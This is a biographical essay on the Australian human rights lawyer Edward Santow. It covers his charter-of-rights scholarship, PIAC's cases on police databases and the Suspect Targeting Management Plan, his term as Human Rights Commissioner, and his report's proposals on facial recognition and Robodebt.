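# Edward Santow's career: from public interest lawyer to director of the Human Technology Institute

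## Legal training and the case for a charter of rights, to 2010

Edward Santow is an Australian human rights lawyer. He was the country's Human Rights Commissioner from 2016 to 2021 and then co-founded the Human Technology Institute (HTI) at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS). The institute works on the skills, tools and policy needed for technology to respect human rights. Santow's main subject is now artificial intelligence, but he studied literature, politics and law, and until 2010 he taught and wrote about constitutions, courts and parliaments.

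His main posts, in order:

- Until October 2010: senior lecturer in law at the University of New South Wales (UNSW)
- October 2010 to 2016: chief executive of the Public Interest Advocacy Centre (PIAC), a Sydney non-profit that pursues human rights through test cases and policy work
- August 2016 to 28 July 2021: Human Rights Commissioner at the Australian Human Rights Commission, the national human rights body
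- Since September 2021: Industry Professor – Responsible Technology at UTS, and later also director of policy and governance at HTI, which opened in October 2022

The exact dates of Santow's time at the Australian Human Rights Commission come from its *Former Human Rights Commissioner* page, and his starting date at UTS comes from The Wigs, a legal podcast that interviewed him.

### Education and first jobs

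Santow earned a Bachelor of Arts in English and Government and a Bachelor of Laws at the University of Sydney, then a master's degree in public law at Cambridge, according to the speaker's note UTS published for his 2019 graduation address. Most of his work before 2010 was in public law, which covers what governments may do and how people can challenge them.

He began as a judge's associate, a junior lawyer who assists a single judge. In *Still on a learning curve*, an interview in QLS Proctor, the magazine of Queensland's solicitors, he remembered thinking that the 13 other associates in his group all knew more than he did, and fearing that someone was about to find him out. He did not name the judge or the court.

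He also worked for the Australian Law Reform Commission, the federal body that reviews laws and proposes changes to them, and in private practice at the firm now called King & Wood Mallesons. In 2004 he was admitted as a solicitor of the Supreme Court of New South Wales and joined a project, funded partly or wholly by the European Union, that examined anti-discrimination legislation in Europe, North America and Australia. These details come from PIAC's 2010 notice welcoming him, which also lists his voluntary work, including as vice-president of the Refugee Advice and Casework Service.

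At UNSW he taught administrative, constitutional, human rights and public law. At the university's Gilbert + Tobin Centre of Public Law, he directed the Charter of Human Rights Project, which dealt with charters of rights (laws that list human rights and require government to respect them). He also co-directed the centre's Terrorism and Law Project.

Santow published little under his own name in the second of these posts. The Gilbert + Tobin Centre of Public Law's *Terrorism and War Archive* lists well over a hundred articles, interviews and submissions on subjects such as control orders, the banning of organisations and the detention of David Hicks at Guantanamo Bay. Most are by his colleagues Andrew Lynch, Nicola McGarrity and George Williams. Santow has one entry, a 2009 piece for Australian Policy Online called "A Christmas truce in the war on terror". He may have contributed to others,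 since some entries credit only "Centre staff", but he published mainly on the charter.

Some of this work carried over into his time as Commissioner, when he was responsible for refugees, counter-terrorism and national security, all of which he had worked on by 2010. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Farewell Human Rights Commissioner Edward Santow* names his UNSW and Gilbert + Tobin posts among the experience he brought to the role. The Commission's page on him lists his areas of expertise as human rights, public law and discrimination law. Santow told QLS Proctor that his interest in AI began at PIAC, and nothing in the record of earlier years suggests it began sooner. PIAC's 2010 notice lists his subjects, employers and committees, none of which has to do with technology.

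### How Australian law protects rights

Australia has no national charter of rights. The rights that people can enforce against the federal government are scattered across separate statutes. In *The Act That Dares Not Speak Its Name*, a law journal article, Santow (2010) sorted human rights legislation into three forms. The first protects one right in many settings, as the Racial Discrimination Act 1975 and the Privacy Act 1988 do. The second protects several rights within one activity, as employment law does at work. The third is a general statute that sets out the most important rights and gives all of them special protection. Australians accept the first two forms almost without controversy, but they have argued about general statutes since before Federation. The article's mention of privacy is about as close as it comes to discussing technology.

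The conventions that drafted the Australian Constitution in the 1890s considered a bill of rights and rejected it. A parliamentary committee stopped another proposal in 1929, and a third failed at a referendum in 1944. Six bills to protect rights through an ordinary Act of Parliament followed between 1973 and 2001, and all failed or lapsed. The Australian Capital Territory passed a Human Rights Act in 2004 and Victoria passed a charter in 2006, but neither law governs federal agencies.

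Under Australian law, people cannot enforce treaty rights in court until Parliament writes those rights into legislation. The Australian Human Rights Commission argued in *National Human Rights Consultation* (2009), its submission to the inquiry of that name, that Parliament had not done this adequately and that the Constitution did not fully protect human rights.

### The consultation of 2009

That inquiry was the best chance for a federal charter in a generation. The Attorney-General announced it on 10 December 2008 and gave it to an independent committee chaired by Frank Brennan, a Jesuit priest and lawyer. The other members were a broadcaster, a former federal police commissioner and an Indigenous barrister. The terms of reference ruled out a bill of rights in the Constitution, so the committee could propose at most an ordinary statute, which a later parliament could amend or repeal.

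Brennan described the public hearings in Open Forum's *National Human Rights Online Consultation* (2009). Hundreds of people came in the capital cities and dozens in remote towns. Some spoke about ageing relatives or homeless acquaintances. Others raised well-known cases, including that of Ahmed al-Kateb, a stateless man. The High Court had upheld his potentially indefinite immigration detention in 2004.

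Of the nearly 35,000 submissions, 29,153 (83 per cent) supported a Human Rights Act and 4,203 opposed one. An opinion poll that the committee commissioned found 57 per cent in favour, 14 per cent against and 30 per cent neutral. The poll is the better guide to what Australians thought, because people who write to an inquiry choose themselves. Brennan later recalled, in a lecture published in Eureka Street, that the activist group GetUp! and Amnesty International had run strong campaigns for an Act. He had counted about 13,000 submissions in mid-May, so more than half arrived later, most of them presumably in the four weeks before the deadline. Supporters also outnumbered opponents in the poll, by four to one, but their support was less intense, since almost a third of the people questioned had no view either way.

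The committee reported in October 2009 and recommended a Human Rights Act based on the dialogue model, a term from Canada for a system in which parliament, government and courts each have a part in protecting rights. Each bill going into Parliament would need a statement on its compatibility with human rights, and a joint committee of both houses would check it. Public authorities would have to act compatibly with the civil and political rights listed in the Act. Courts would read other federal laws consistently with those rights as far as each law's purpose allowed. If they could not, the High Court could declare the law incompatible. The law would stay in force, but the government would have to respond publicly.

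Santow had made his own submission in favour of such an Act. In *Submission to the National Consultation on Human Rights* (2009), academics at Monash University went further, preferring an instrument modelled on the Canadian charter, with either constitutional force or special protection against repeal. A British-style statute was their second choice.

The government took neither course and on 21 April 2010 announced a Human Rights Framework, with more money for human rights education, a national action plan and a new parliamentary committee to check bills against seven United Nations treaties. It declined to introduce a Human Rights Act because the idea was divisive, and put off the question until a review in 2014. Brennan thought that the Act's supporters had made this decision easier. He said in the lecture that the campaign groups largely stopped campaigning once his committee had reported,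 while the Australian Christian Lobby and the leaders of the Anglican and Catholic churches in Sydney campaigned against the proposal. That left lawyers as its chief advocates, and opponents could say that lawyers stood to gain from more litigation.

### Santow's argument

Santow was one of those lawyers, and his article came out in the same month as the Framework. It started from an oddity in the committee's report rather than repeating the case for an Act. Besides proposing an Act, the committee had made a second set of recommendations that would put similar mechanisms into existing statutes without using the words "Human Rights Act". Santow suspected that this was marketing, and compared it to a chef selling blood sausage to squeamish diners as black pudding. He then went through the main features of the dialogue model one at a time to see whether the second set of recommendations in fact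 amounted to the same thing as the Act.

The list of rights came first. The alternative scheme had a longer list than the Act, since it included rights to health, education and an adequate standard of living. But the committee seemed to expect the government to draw up the list by itself, with no vote in Parliament. Santow also found a contradiction. The committee had kept courts from enforcing these economic and social rights under the Act, on the Solicitor-General's advice that they might be too indefinite for judges to apply under the Constitution. Yet its alternative told courts to interpret every federal law in the light of the same rights. If the advice was right, he reasoned, it had to apply to both. (Stephen Gageler, one of the two lawyers who gave that advice, wrote the foreword to the UNSW Law Journal's *The Future of Human Rights in Australia* (2010), the issue in which the article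 appeared.)

He found a larger difference in the duties of government, and this is his article's best argument for a charter. Under the Act, an official who breached someone's rights would be acting unlawfully, and the victim could go to court and in some cases win damages. Under the alternative, officials would only have to consider rights as one factor among many, and could then decide against them. The victim could have the decision set aside or made again but could not get damages. The duty to consider rights would also be part of the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977, which does not cover decisions under the Migration Act. The scheme would therefore do nothing directly for refugees and people in immigration detention, whose treatment had been among the committee's concerns. It also would not have applied in 2001, when the government turned away the freighter Tampa with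 rescued asylum seekers on board, because the courts held that ministers had acted under executive power and not under a statute.

The two schemes had almost the same wording on interpretation, but only the Act let the High Court declare a law incompatible with rights and so require a minister to respond.

The one feature the government had adopted was the checking of bills by a parliamentary committee. Few rights are absolute, so such a committee has to decide when a law may limit one. A Human Rights Act would have supplied a test based on how important the law's purpose is, how far it limits the right, and whether a milder measure would work. The Framework had no such test. Santow and George Williams had already complained to a parliamentary inquiry that the existing committees had no guidance on which rights to consider. Santow expected the new committee to have a similar weakness, and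 concluded that even the full alternative scheme would amount to an "ersatz" Human Rights Act.

### Judges and parliament

Opponents, by contrast, objected that any Act of this kind would move power from elected politicians to judges. In their submission to the consultation, Tom Campbell and Nicholas Barry argued that Parliament could formally ignore a declaration that a law was incompatible with human rights, but a government that did so would look arrogant and careless of people's rights. They expected governments to give way nearly every time, so courts would prevail without any formal power to strike down laws. The legal scholar James Allan, among others, added that ministers and committees would stop thinking about rights for themselves and start guessing what a court would say.

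Some of the opposition was less careful, and its objections were hard to reconcile. In *Toothless, Trojan or true to Trinitarian anthropology*, a talk to a sceptical audience published in Eureka Street, Brennan noted that his chairman that evening thought the proposed charter a toothless tiger, while Cardinal George Pell, the Catholic archbishop of Sydney, called the recommendations a Trojan horse that people would use against religious schools and hospitals.

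Santow answered Campbell and Barry with examples of legislatures responding to court decisions. After the High Court recognised Indigenous land rights in the Mabo and Wik cases, the Australian Parliament passed laws that limited them. When Britain's highest court declared in 2004 that detaining terrorist suspects without trial was incompatible with their rights, the British Parliament replaced detention with "control orders", which restricted suspects in other ways and kept much of the original aim. In Canada, legislatures responded to 80 per cent of the decisions between 1982 and 1997 that struck down a law under the charter. In 85 per cent of those responses, they amended the law, usually keeping its purpose.

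This is decent evidence that parliaments do not always defer to the courts, but it does not fully answer the objection. Mabo and Wik were decided without a federal charter, so they cannot show how Parliament would behave under one. Canadian courts can strike laws down, so a legislature has to act if it wants to keep its policy. Santow reported that the British Parliament had responded to every declaration in the Act's first decade, which is roughly what Campbell and Barry would have predicted. He did not deny that declarations put pressure on Parliament, but he thought this "no bad thing", provided that Parliament made the final decision on how to respond. The two sides were closer on the facts than they sounded, but they disagreed about whether a court should have that much influence.

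He also acknowledged that scrutiny by parliamentarians might achieve little. In the most thorough study of Britain's joint committee on human rights, only 3 per cent of the bills examined had amendments that could be traced to the committee's work. In New Zealand, the Attorney-General had concluded that compulsory health warnings on alcohol would infringe the drink makers' freedom of expression, a reading Santow thought idiosyncratic. He believed that a Human Rights Act would make such failures less likely, though he accepted that nobody could make the comparison needed to test this.

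Santow wrote that an effective national system of rights protection would remain a remote prospect if reform ended with the Framework. So far he has been right, as there is still no federal charter. The Human Rights Commission recommended a Human Rights Act again in 2022 and 2023 (Chen, 2024), and in March 2023 the Attorney-General, Mark Dreyfus, referred the question to the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights, which the Framework had promised. In the committee's report, the Parliament of Australia's chapter *Developing a culture of respect for human rights* records that many submitters still saw an enforceable Act as the groundwork for everything else. Santow left the university in October 2010 to run PIAC, whose lawyers had to bring their cases under the scattered laws already in force.

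## Police databases, targeted children and the turn to technology, 2010–2016

In October 2010, Santow took over the Public Interest Advocacy Centre (PIAC), an independent legal centre that had opened in 1982. It runs test cases, known as strategic litigation, to change a law or practice as well as to help the client. PIAC's *NSW Parliamentary Inquiry into the Adequacy of Youth Diversion Programs* (2018), a submission made after Santow left, lists concerns including homelessness, access to energy and water for people on low incomes, medical care in detention and the exercise of police power. The list mentions technology only in a reference to online services for people with disability.

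Santow ran the organisation until June 2016. Two disputes from those years, both about children and police records, are relevant to how he came to work on technology.

### Bail conditions that no longer existed

The Konneh class action, which PIAC began in 2011, was about children whom police had arrested for breaching bail conditions that no longer existed. A court that grants bail can attach conditions, such as a curfew, and can later change or end them. Police looked up the conditions in the main New South Wales police database, the Computerised Operational Policing System (COPS), which was not always up to date. An officer who stopped a child at night might see a curfew that a magistrate had already lifted. The case settled for $1.85 million.

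This was a failure of record-keeping and involved no prediction or scoring. An outdated entry could still mislead any officer who consulted it, and a child who told the officer that the curfew had ended was contradicting the official record.

Better records would have addressed only some of the Public Interest Advocacy Centre's concerns. In its 2018 submission, the centre complained that police often arrested young people when a warning, a caution or a notice to attend court would have been enough. It wanted bail law to make arrest a last resort when someone breached their conditions, and to require officers to consider the person's age first.

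### Santow's account of the Suspect Targeting Management Plan

Santow traces his interest in AI to other PIAC clients, young people who received free legal help after bad experiences with the police. He told QLS Proctor that some were as young as 12, most had not been accused of a serious offence, and all had dark skin. The police eventually disclosed that they had a list, the Suspect Targeting Management Plan (STMP). Santow and his colleagues could learn nothing more until a minister, under questioning in parliament, admitted that an "algorithm or AI-based system" was picking out young people from the criminal justice database.

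He has told the story several times since, with slightly different details. In his speech at the launch of HTI, Santow (2022) described a child whom police approached at school, in the street and at home between midnight and 6am, and said that police had made the list with an algorithm "trained on" the database. LexisNexis' *Q&A with Authors Edward Santow and Daniel Nellor*, about their 2024 book, describes the algorithm as "misfiring". The journalist Soumoshree Mukherjee, summarising a podcast interview with him, wrote that "almost all" of the young clients had dark skin.

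The minister's admission is the hardest part to confirm. In these accounts, Santow doesn't name the minister or say when the admission was made. The *Operation Tepito Final Report* (2023), by the Law Enforcement Conduct Commission (LECC), the watchdog that investigates the state's police, has an appendix on what members of the New South Wales Parliament and police witnesses said about the scheme. No minister in it mentions an algorithm. The appendix begins in November 2017, more than a year after Santow left PIAC, so it would not include an earlier answer. But lawyers who studied the scheme in 2017 still complained that the public knew little about it. Either they overlooked the admission, or it came later than Santow's story implies.

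The figures Santow quotes also seem to come from a later period. In the launch speech he said Parliament had learned that more than half of the children on the list were Aboriginal. In November 2017 the police commissioner put the Aboriginal share at about 55 per cent, but that was for people of all ages. The share among children was 41 per cent in the year to August 2018. A police answer in 2021 put the share among young people above half, at 119 of the 209 targeted since November 2020. Santow's statement was therefore accurate by the time he made it, but it doesn't describe what Parliament knew about the list when he was at PIAC.

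### How police chose and scored their targets

The best evidence on the scheme his clients encountered is the Law Enforcement Conduct Commission's *Operation Tepito Interim Report* (2020). The commission obtained police records on all 429 people under 18 whom police nominated for the scheme between August 2016 and August 2018. That period starts just after Santow left, but police were still using the version of the policy they had introduced in 2005.

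Under that policy, officers in each local command began with people they already knew as offenders. They were supposed to consult charge histories, information about local crime and material from the prison service. The LECC thought that in practice they chose targets in an "unstructured and ad hoc manner", which risked real or perceived bias. A command filled in the risk assessment only after deciding that someone was likely to be a suitable target.

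The assessment had two parts. For the "crime environment", officers ranked up to 13 kinds of crime, such as assault or burglary, by the risk each posed in their area, and then scored the nominee on each one from police records and intelligence. For the "person disposition", they scored six things:

- how many offences they believed the person had committed
- time in prison or other detention
- addiction or disorder
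- violence
- criminal associates
- involvement in crime as a juvenile

The tool then cross-referenced the two results to give an overall risk rating from very low to extreme. According to the policy, it calculated this rating automatically, but much of its input was police opinion. A nominee could score points because officers believed he had an addiction or belonged to a criminal network.

A police command could target a child whatever their risk rating. Two of the children were rated low risk, 66 medium, 226 high and 130 extreme. In the two low-risk cases, police noted the rating but gave no explicit reason for targeting the child anyway.

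The Law Enforcement Conduct Commission concluded that the STMP assessment was not fit for purpose. Police had designed it for adults, and its one measure of youth crime was offending before the age of 16, which put children aged 10 and 15 in the same category. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had tested whether the scores predicted reoffending. The force's Youth Command was already using a different tool, developed in Canada and adapted for Australia, that covered more than 40 factors linked to youth crime. The commission did accept that the STMP assessment was "a rational process informed by experience" and might support sensible, if uncertain, conclusions.

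After the scoring, the command drew up a Target Action Plan. The plan could include help, such as a referral to a police youth club, but the most common actions were what the policy called overt strategies, including patrols past the target's home and "stop, search and detain". Officers received their tasks at fortnightly meetings and recorded each contact in COPS. In practice, 28 of the children had no plan, but police still recorded contacts with 21 of them.

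### The children on the list

Police had charged the 429 children an average of 26 times each before putting them on the scheme. This contrasts with Santow's description of clients who mostly had not been accused of anything serious. However, not every charge is for a serious offence, and the children who went to PIAC for help may not have been typical.

Charges are also a poor guide to guilt. The Law Enforcement Conduct Commission compared one young person's police record with the court results. Police had alleged 119 offences over four years, and the courts found eight proven. In 37 per cent of the dismissals, the court recorded that the prosecution had not shown the child knew the act was seriously wrong. The commission suggested that police should consider only offences that a court had upheld. The police answered that waiting for the courts would prevent them from intervening early,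 and that a child's understanding of right and wrong changes with age. The same gap between police records and court decisions caused the arrests in Konneh, but here the police defended it as policy.

Four children had no charges. The youngest was an Aboriginal child in rural New South Wales who was nine when first nominated. Police had already listed the child as a victim of domestic violence or a child at risk in at least 32 reports, and as a person of interest in another 32, including eight about break-ins. The child's risk score was 265, rated "high". Records of police contact under the scheme begin in November 2014, when Santow was still at PIAC. Over three years, police stopped and spoke to the child locally 13 times, issued seven move-on orders, visited the home repeatedly and served a notice banning the child from the library. The action plan on file, from 2018, contained no supportive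 measures. After becoming a target, the child faced 94 charges.

The LECC and the police disagreed about how many of the children were Indigenous. Alerts in COPS marked 307 of the 429, or 72 per cent, as possibly Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. Police said this exaggerated the number, because some people wrongly identify themselves as Indigenous, by accident or on purpose. Their own statistical method, which weighs a person's answers across different incidents, gave 200 of 429, or 47 per cent. (The main text of the interim report gives 42 per cent, but the police response it quotes gives 47.) Each of these figures is many times the Indigenous share of the state's population, which Santow puts at under 3 per cent.

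The LECC's figures cover only the children whom police nominated. Without figures for those they considered and passed over, it is impossible to tell whether the officers' choices or the scoring caused the imbalance. Both probably contributed, since officers chose whom to assess and then scored them on matters such as detention and addiction, which tend to go with poverty. Sixty-three per cent of the children lived in the poorer half of postcodes. The police commissioner, Michael Fuller, denied that racial bias was the reason and pointed to the assessments that local commands had made.

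### The 2017 study and the police defence

The scheme became a public controversy only after Santow had left. On 25 October 2017 the Youth Justice Coalition, a network of youth workers, lawyers and academics in which PIAC was a leading member, published *Policing Young People in NSW*, by Vicki Sentas of UNSW and Camilla Pandolfini of PIAC. The study is now on the website of PIAC's successor, the Justice and Equity Centre. The Centre's press release, *Secret NSW Police policy harmful to young people*, called the study the first publicly available analysis of how the scheme affected people under 25.

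Sentas and Pandolfini had limited evidence: case studies from interviews with lawyers, case law, published police guidance and some police figures. According to Towards Truth's *Pre-emptive policing*, a web page on the scheme and its effect on Aboriginal people, those figures covered 10 of the state's 76 local commands in 2014–15. In that sample, 44.1 per cent of targets were Aboriginal and 23.5 per cent were under 18. The study's main recommendation was that police stop using the scheme on children.

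UNSW Sydney's *Just the tip of the iceberg* (2023) credits the study with starting the LECC's investigation, but the LECC said only that the study had "partly informed" its decision.

The police called the study limited and biased. They told the Law Enforcement Conduct Commission that the study relied on old sources and undated anecdotes, and that some of its cases were only "suspected", so nobody could tell whether those young people had been on the scheme. These are fair criticisms of the study, but they matter less for the commission's findings, which came from the police's own records.

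The police had other points in their favour. In September 2018 a parliamentary committee found that the scheme was an important tool for community safety and should stay, but asked for limits on its use with children. The LECC had also looked into a series of individual complaints, several passed on by the Youth Justice Coalition, and made no adverse finding against the police in any of them. In 2023 the police objected that the LECC had spoken to no victims of crime, had not asked what would happen to crime if the scheme ended, and had consulted a narrow group, many of whom had worked on the 2017 study.

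Nobody could have answered that last question, because the police had never properly evaluated the scheme. Fuller told Parliament that proactive policing reduces offending. Santow told QLS Proctor that the scheme did not work, since constant harassment does not make young people trust the police. Neither had a study to support his claim. The individual records don't settle the question either. The nine-year-old's charges rose from none to 94, while a 17-year-old with 146 charges received only nine more, but both children might have been charged just as often without the scheme.

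### A computer-generated shortlist

Police accepted all 15 recommendations in the interim report, among them that they create a valid risk assessment for children. In November 2020 they brought in a new version of the scheme, known as STMP III. For the first time, a computer system called Chimera produced a list of possible targets. It ranked people by a Crime Severity Index, which worked as follows:

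1. Police took the offence's place in a national ranking of seriousness and subtracted it from 185. Murder, which ranks first, scored 184.
2. The system added up a person's record, usually over six months, giving most weight to charges and less to police reports and court orders.
3. Anyone with more than 400 points appeared on the list.

The outcome of a charge in court did not affect the score. The police also admitted that one assault could add points twice, once as a report and once as a charge. They said they had set the threshold at 400 partly to allow for this.

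This version comes closest to Santow's description of a system drawing young people's names from a police database, but it arrived more than four years after he left PIAC. Officers could still ignore it. The Law Enforcement Conduct Commission examined 133 young people from the first six months and found that 38 had scored under 400, including five who scored zero. A police evaluation in 2022 found that only 16 per cent of crime managers were using the index to nominate targets. A police survey the next year found that no intelligence officers relied on the score alone and many relied only on local knowledge.

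The new version did little to change how police treated the children. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander young people made up 48 per cent of the 133. Some officers appeared to treat being on the list as sufficient grounds for a search, which was or may have been unlawful. In May 2023 the LECC told the police that it had no confidence that more training or another change of policy would solve the problems, and proposed a formal finding of maladministration. On 3 October the police replied that they had stopped using the scheme on children and would end it for adults in December. The LECC then decided that a formal finding was unnecessary, but published its opinion that the scheme had met the legal threshold for one.

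### Discretion, scoring or AI

Others besides Santow called the scheme an algorithm. UNSW Law, announcing the 2017 study, described police as using "a computer algorithm" to calculate a person's risk, and Englezos (2023), in *Policing by algorithm*, also classed the scheme as one. The word fits the risk assessment in the broad sense of a fixed procedure that turns inputs into a result.

In Santow's time the STMP relied mainly on officers' discretion, and officers were free to disregard its scoring sheet. On the evidence the LECC gathered, the scheme was not AI in any useful sense. An algorithm trained on a database works out from past cases which features go with later offending, but police chose the STMP's measures themselves. They drew on an American review of crime prevention and, as the LECC put it, "common sense" approaches to repeat offenders when developing the scheme. Even the 2020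 index was a sum with weights that police had set.

If a trained system had absorbed old prejudices, as Santow suggested in the launch speech, the obvious remedy would be to test it and then correct it or switch it off. But if the STMP's risk assessment had been switched off, officers would still have chosen the same children and visited the same homes. The Youth Justice Coalition made a similar point to the LECC when it argued that no guided risk assessment could fix the selection process.

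Santow's broader lesson depends less on the label. Mukherjee reported that he came to see that a system designed to be more data-driven could "go terribly wrong at scale". The scheme was large, with 2,221 people on it in 2021–22, more than half of them Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. A statewide policy and a shared database were enough for it to reach that size. But each command set its own threshold for choosing a child, so the scheme did not repeat one mistake everywhere, as a faulty computer program does. Konneh is the better example of bad data doing harm at scale, but Santow did not mention it to QLS Proctor or in the launch speech.

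## Human Rights Commissioner, 2016–2021

Santow became Human Rights Commissioner in August 2016, after Tim Wilson resigned to stand for Parliament as a Liberal. SBS News' *Former Liberal senator among newly appointed discrimination commissioners* calls the job "freedom commissioner", and the Attorney-General, George Brandis, seems to have seen it similarly. According to Lawyers Weekly's *New Commonwealth DPP and Commissioners appointed*, Brandis praised Santow's knowledge of human rights and was confident that he would "successfully prosecute the case for our fundamental political freedoms". Neither article mentions technology.

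The Commissioner can hold inquiries, visit detention centres, advise ministers and publish reports, but cannot compel the government to act on any recommendation. Because Australia has no federal charter of rights, the Commissioner must often rely on treaties that courts cannot enforce.

Besides refugees, national security and technology, Santow's remit covered freedom of expression and the rights of LGBTI people, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission. He also worked on implementing the Optional Protocol to the Convention Against Torture, a United Nations treaty that provides for independent inspections of prisons and other places of detention.

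### Immigration detention and COVID-19

In the second half of 2019 the Australian Human Rights Commission inspected every immigration detention facility on the Australian mainland. Some held more people than they were meant to, and some dormitories were overcrowded. People generally shared bedrooms, toilets and showers, and many had existing health problems. In *Immigration detention concerns deepen*, the Commission's announcement of the findings, Santow said that over the years the Commission had identified many people whose detention was not justified under human rights law.

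Crowding became more dangerous when COVID-19 arrived, and in July 2020 the Commission began a review of how the Department of Home Affairs and its contractors were handling the risk. In *Management of COVID-19 risks in immigration detention*, McBurney, Santow and Howell (2021) argued above all that the government should detain fewer people. Britain had cut the number of people in closed immigration detention by about 39 per cent, Canada by 66 per cent and the United States by 69 per cent. In Australia the number rose by nearly 12 per cent in the six months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. The other countries had far more infection and so a stronger reason to release people, but in March 2020 Australian infectious disease specialists had also called for a significant reduction.

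The review also found that some bedrooms had less than four square metres per person, and that most people slept in bunk beds, which made it impossible to keep 1.5 metres apart. In September 2020 the department counted 247 people in detention who were especially vulnerable to the virus. Santow wanted the government to release them or at least give them single rooms. He also thought some precautions went too far, such as quarantining people without symptoms for 14 days, often in prison-like buildings, after they had been out to an appointment.

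Nobody in detention had tested positive. Santow acknowledged this as an achievement for the government, but it was partly luck, since few people in Australia had the virus at the time. He was most worried about Christmas Island, a remote territory where the government had reopened a detention centre to relieve crowding. The island had no acute medical care, and he told the news agency AAP, in a story carried by the Armidale Express, that an outbreak there "could be catastrophic".

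Home Affairs agreed with six of the 20 recommendations, partly agreed with two, "noted" seven and rejected five. The Commission published this response alongside its report in June 2021 and had little power to do more. Santow's former employer, PIAC, welcomed the report. In *Government must reduce numbers in immigration detention to protect from COVID*, PIAC's acting principal solicitor said the government had still not fully dealt with many of the risks she and her colleagues had raised in 2020 on behalf of 14 detained clients.

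### The Human Rights and Technology project

Santow became better known for his work on technology. The Commission's project on the subject began in 2018, and he explained its origins in *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a webinar held by the Australia Institute, a think tank, the day after the project's final report reached Parliament. He described one vision of new technology in which machines took over dirty and dangerous jobs and helped people make better decisions, and a competing vision in which people lost their livelihoods and AI produced new kinds of discrimination. He thought there was some truth in both, and wanted to understand the risks to human rights and draw up a plan to address them.

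This answer did not include the young people on the police list, whom Santow has elsewhere named as the source of his interest in AI. The two accounts are compatible, since a public body needs broader reasons for a three-year project than its Commissioner's experience. The final report does briefly mention the Suspect Targeting Management Plan, as an example that PIAC and others had raised in submissions.

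The Commission consulted the public twice, first on an issues paper and then on a December 2019 discussion paper that proposed reforms. It also held roundtables, interviewed experts and took advice from a reference group that included the AI researcher Toby Walsh and the former chief scientist Alan Finkel. Four partners contributed expertise and some of the money and other resources: the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, the legal publisher LexisNexis and UTS.

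According to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Annual Report 2020–2021*, Santow engaged with about 25,000 people at events related to the project, and the resulting recommendations were "consensus-driven". That term overstates the agreement, since several large companies and Herbert Smith Freehills opposed one of the main proposals.

The resulting *Human Rights and Technology Final Report* (Farthing, Howell and colleagues, 2021) has six authors, including Santow, and makes 38 recommendations. A large part of it is about people with disability, and its recommendations there include more captioning and cheaper broadband. The rest is mostly about "AI-informed decision making", which the authors defined as decisions in which AI is a material factor and which have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. They counted some forms of ordinary automation as AI, though they conceded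 that the term was vague. Their use of the term covers much more than systems that learn from data, which let them treat an automated welfare scheme and a neural network as parts of the same problem.

### A pause on facial recognition

The Commission was mainly worried about the use of facial recognition for one-to-many matching, especially by police. This compares a face with a whole database to find out who the person is. It is harder to do accurately than one-to-one matching, which checks whether someone is who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks for its owner.

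Farthing and colleagues recommended that the federal, state and territory governments pass laws on facial recognition and other biometric technology, and pause its high-risk uses until those laws took effect. The pause would have covered any decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, including decisions by private companies, but people could still have used their faces to unlock their phones. iTnews' *Human Rights Commission calls for temporary ban on 'high-risk' govt facial recognition* presented the recommendation more narrowly, as a ban on government use.

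The authors gave three reasons. The first was that facial recognition made errors, more often with women and people with darker skin. In trials by London's Metropolitan Police, the software produced 42 matches. Operators rejected 16, and officers lost four people in the crowd. Of the 22 people officers stopped, the software had correctly identified eight. The second reason was that agencies were testing the technology on the public in real situations, where they could not easily undo the harm from a mistake. The third was that the technology, combined with the growing number of cameras in public places, could gradually lead to mass surveillance.

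They also described a 2020 ruling by the Court of Appeal of England and Wales that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. Officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, and the force had never checked whether the software had an unacceptable racial or sex bias.

In the webinar, Santow said that one-to-many systems were probably less accurate than any sighted person. The London figures don't support that comparison, because nobody measured how well people would have done at the same task. His stronger argument was that even a perfect system would be worrying, because widespread use would bring Australia closer to a surveillance state. More accurate software weakens his argument about errors but makes the surveillance problem worse.

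Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the Commonwealth Bank and Herbert Smith Freehills opposed even a limited pause. They said it could create uncertainty and slow the adoption of the technology, disadvantaging Australian citizens and industry. The consulting firm KPMG doubted that a pause would have the desired effect when the technology was already in use. There was also evidence of benefits. Investigators had used facial recognition in child exploitation and human trafficking cases, and it had helped to identify people missing after the 2019–20 bushfires. The recommendation treated policing as high-risk and made no explicit exception for such cases, which was a weakness.

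In June 2020, Amazon suspended police use of its facial recognition software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until there was a national law. Both companies accepted that police use was risky, but they did not want Australian governments to impose a wider pause.

Santow answered the argument about innovation by saying that a company can release an unfinished computer game and fix it later, but nobody would accept this from the maker of a medicine or a car. He said that he was not criticising any police force and that some targeted uses might be justified. Lizzie O'Shea, who chaired the campaign group Digital Rights Watch, welcomed the pause but thought that some uses should stop altogether, since a more accurate system would also be more powerful.

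### Robodebt and impact assessments

The Commission's main Australian example of automation going wrong was Robodebt, which the federal government used from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. It worked like this:

1. An algorithm compared a person's income in tax records with the income they had reported to Centrelink, the welfare agency.
2. If the figures did not match, the system treated the difference as evidence that the person had under-reported their income.
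3. It then generated a debt notice and sent it to the person.

The fault was in how the system compared the figures. Tax records gave income for a whole year, but Centrelink assessed people by the fortnight, so the system often spread the annual figure evenly across 26 fortnights. If someone received benefits for six months and then earned $26,000 in the next six, their income averaged $1,000 a fortnight over the year, so they seemed to have hidden income while they were out of work.

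In May 2020 the government promised to refund $721 million to 373,000 people. That November it agreed to settle a class action by paying another $112 million in compensation and dropping $398 million in wrongly raised debts.

To prevent such failures, the Commission wanted a law requiring a human rights impact assessment before any federal agency used AI to make administrative decisions. The agency would have to consult the public, especially the people most likely to be affected, and check whether the system:

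- complied with Australia's human rights obligations
- automated any decision that called for discretion
- allowed for proper review by a person
- had a basis in legislation

Robodebt should have failed on the last point because the debts had no proper legal basis. Consultation might also have exposed the problem with averaging income, since welfare recipients and Centrelink staff knew how irregular people's earnings could be. Victoria Legal Aid and the public sector union both cited Robodebt when they argued for consultation.

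It is less clear that the government would have acted on an assessment. The royal commission into Robodebt, which reported in 2023, found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the scheme would need a change in the law. Officials went ahead without one. They could also have ignored an assessment made inside the same department, although a legal duty to consult the public would have made the problem harder to hide.

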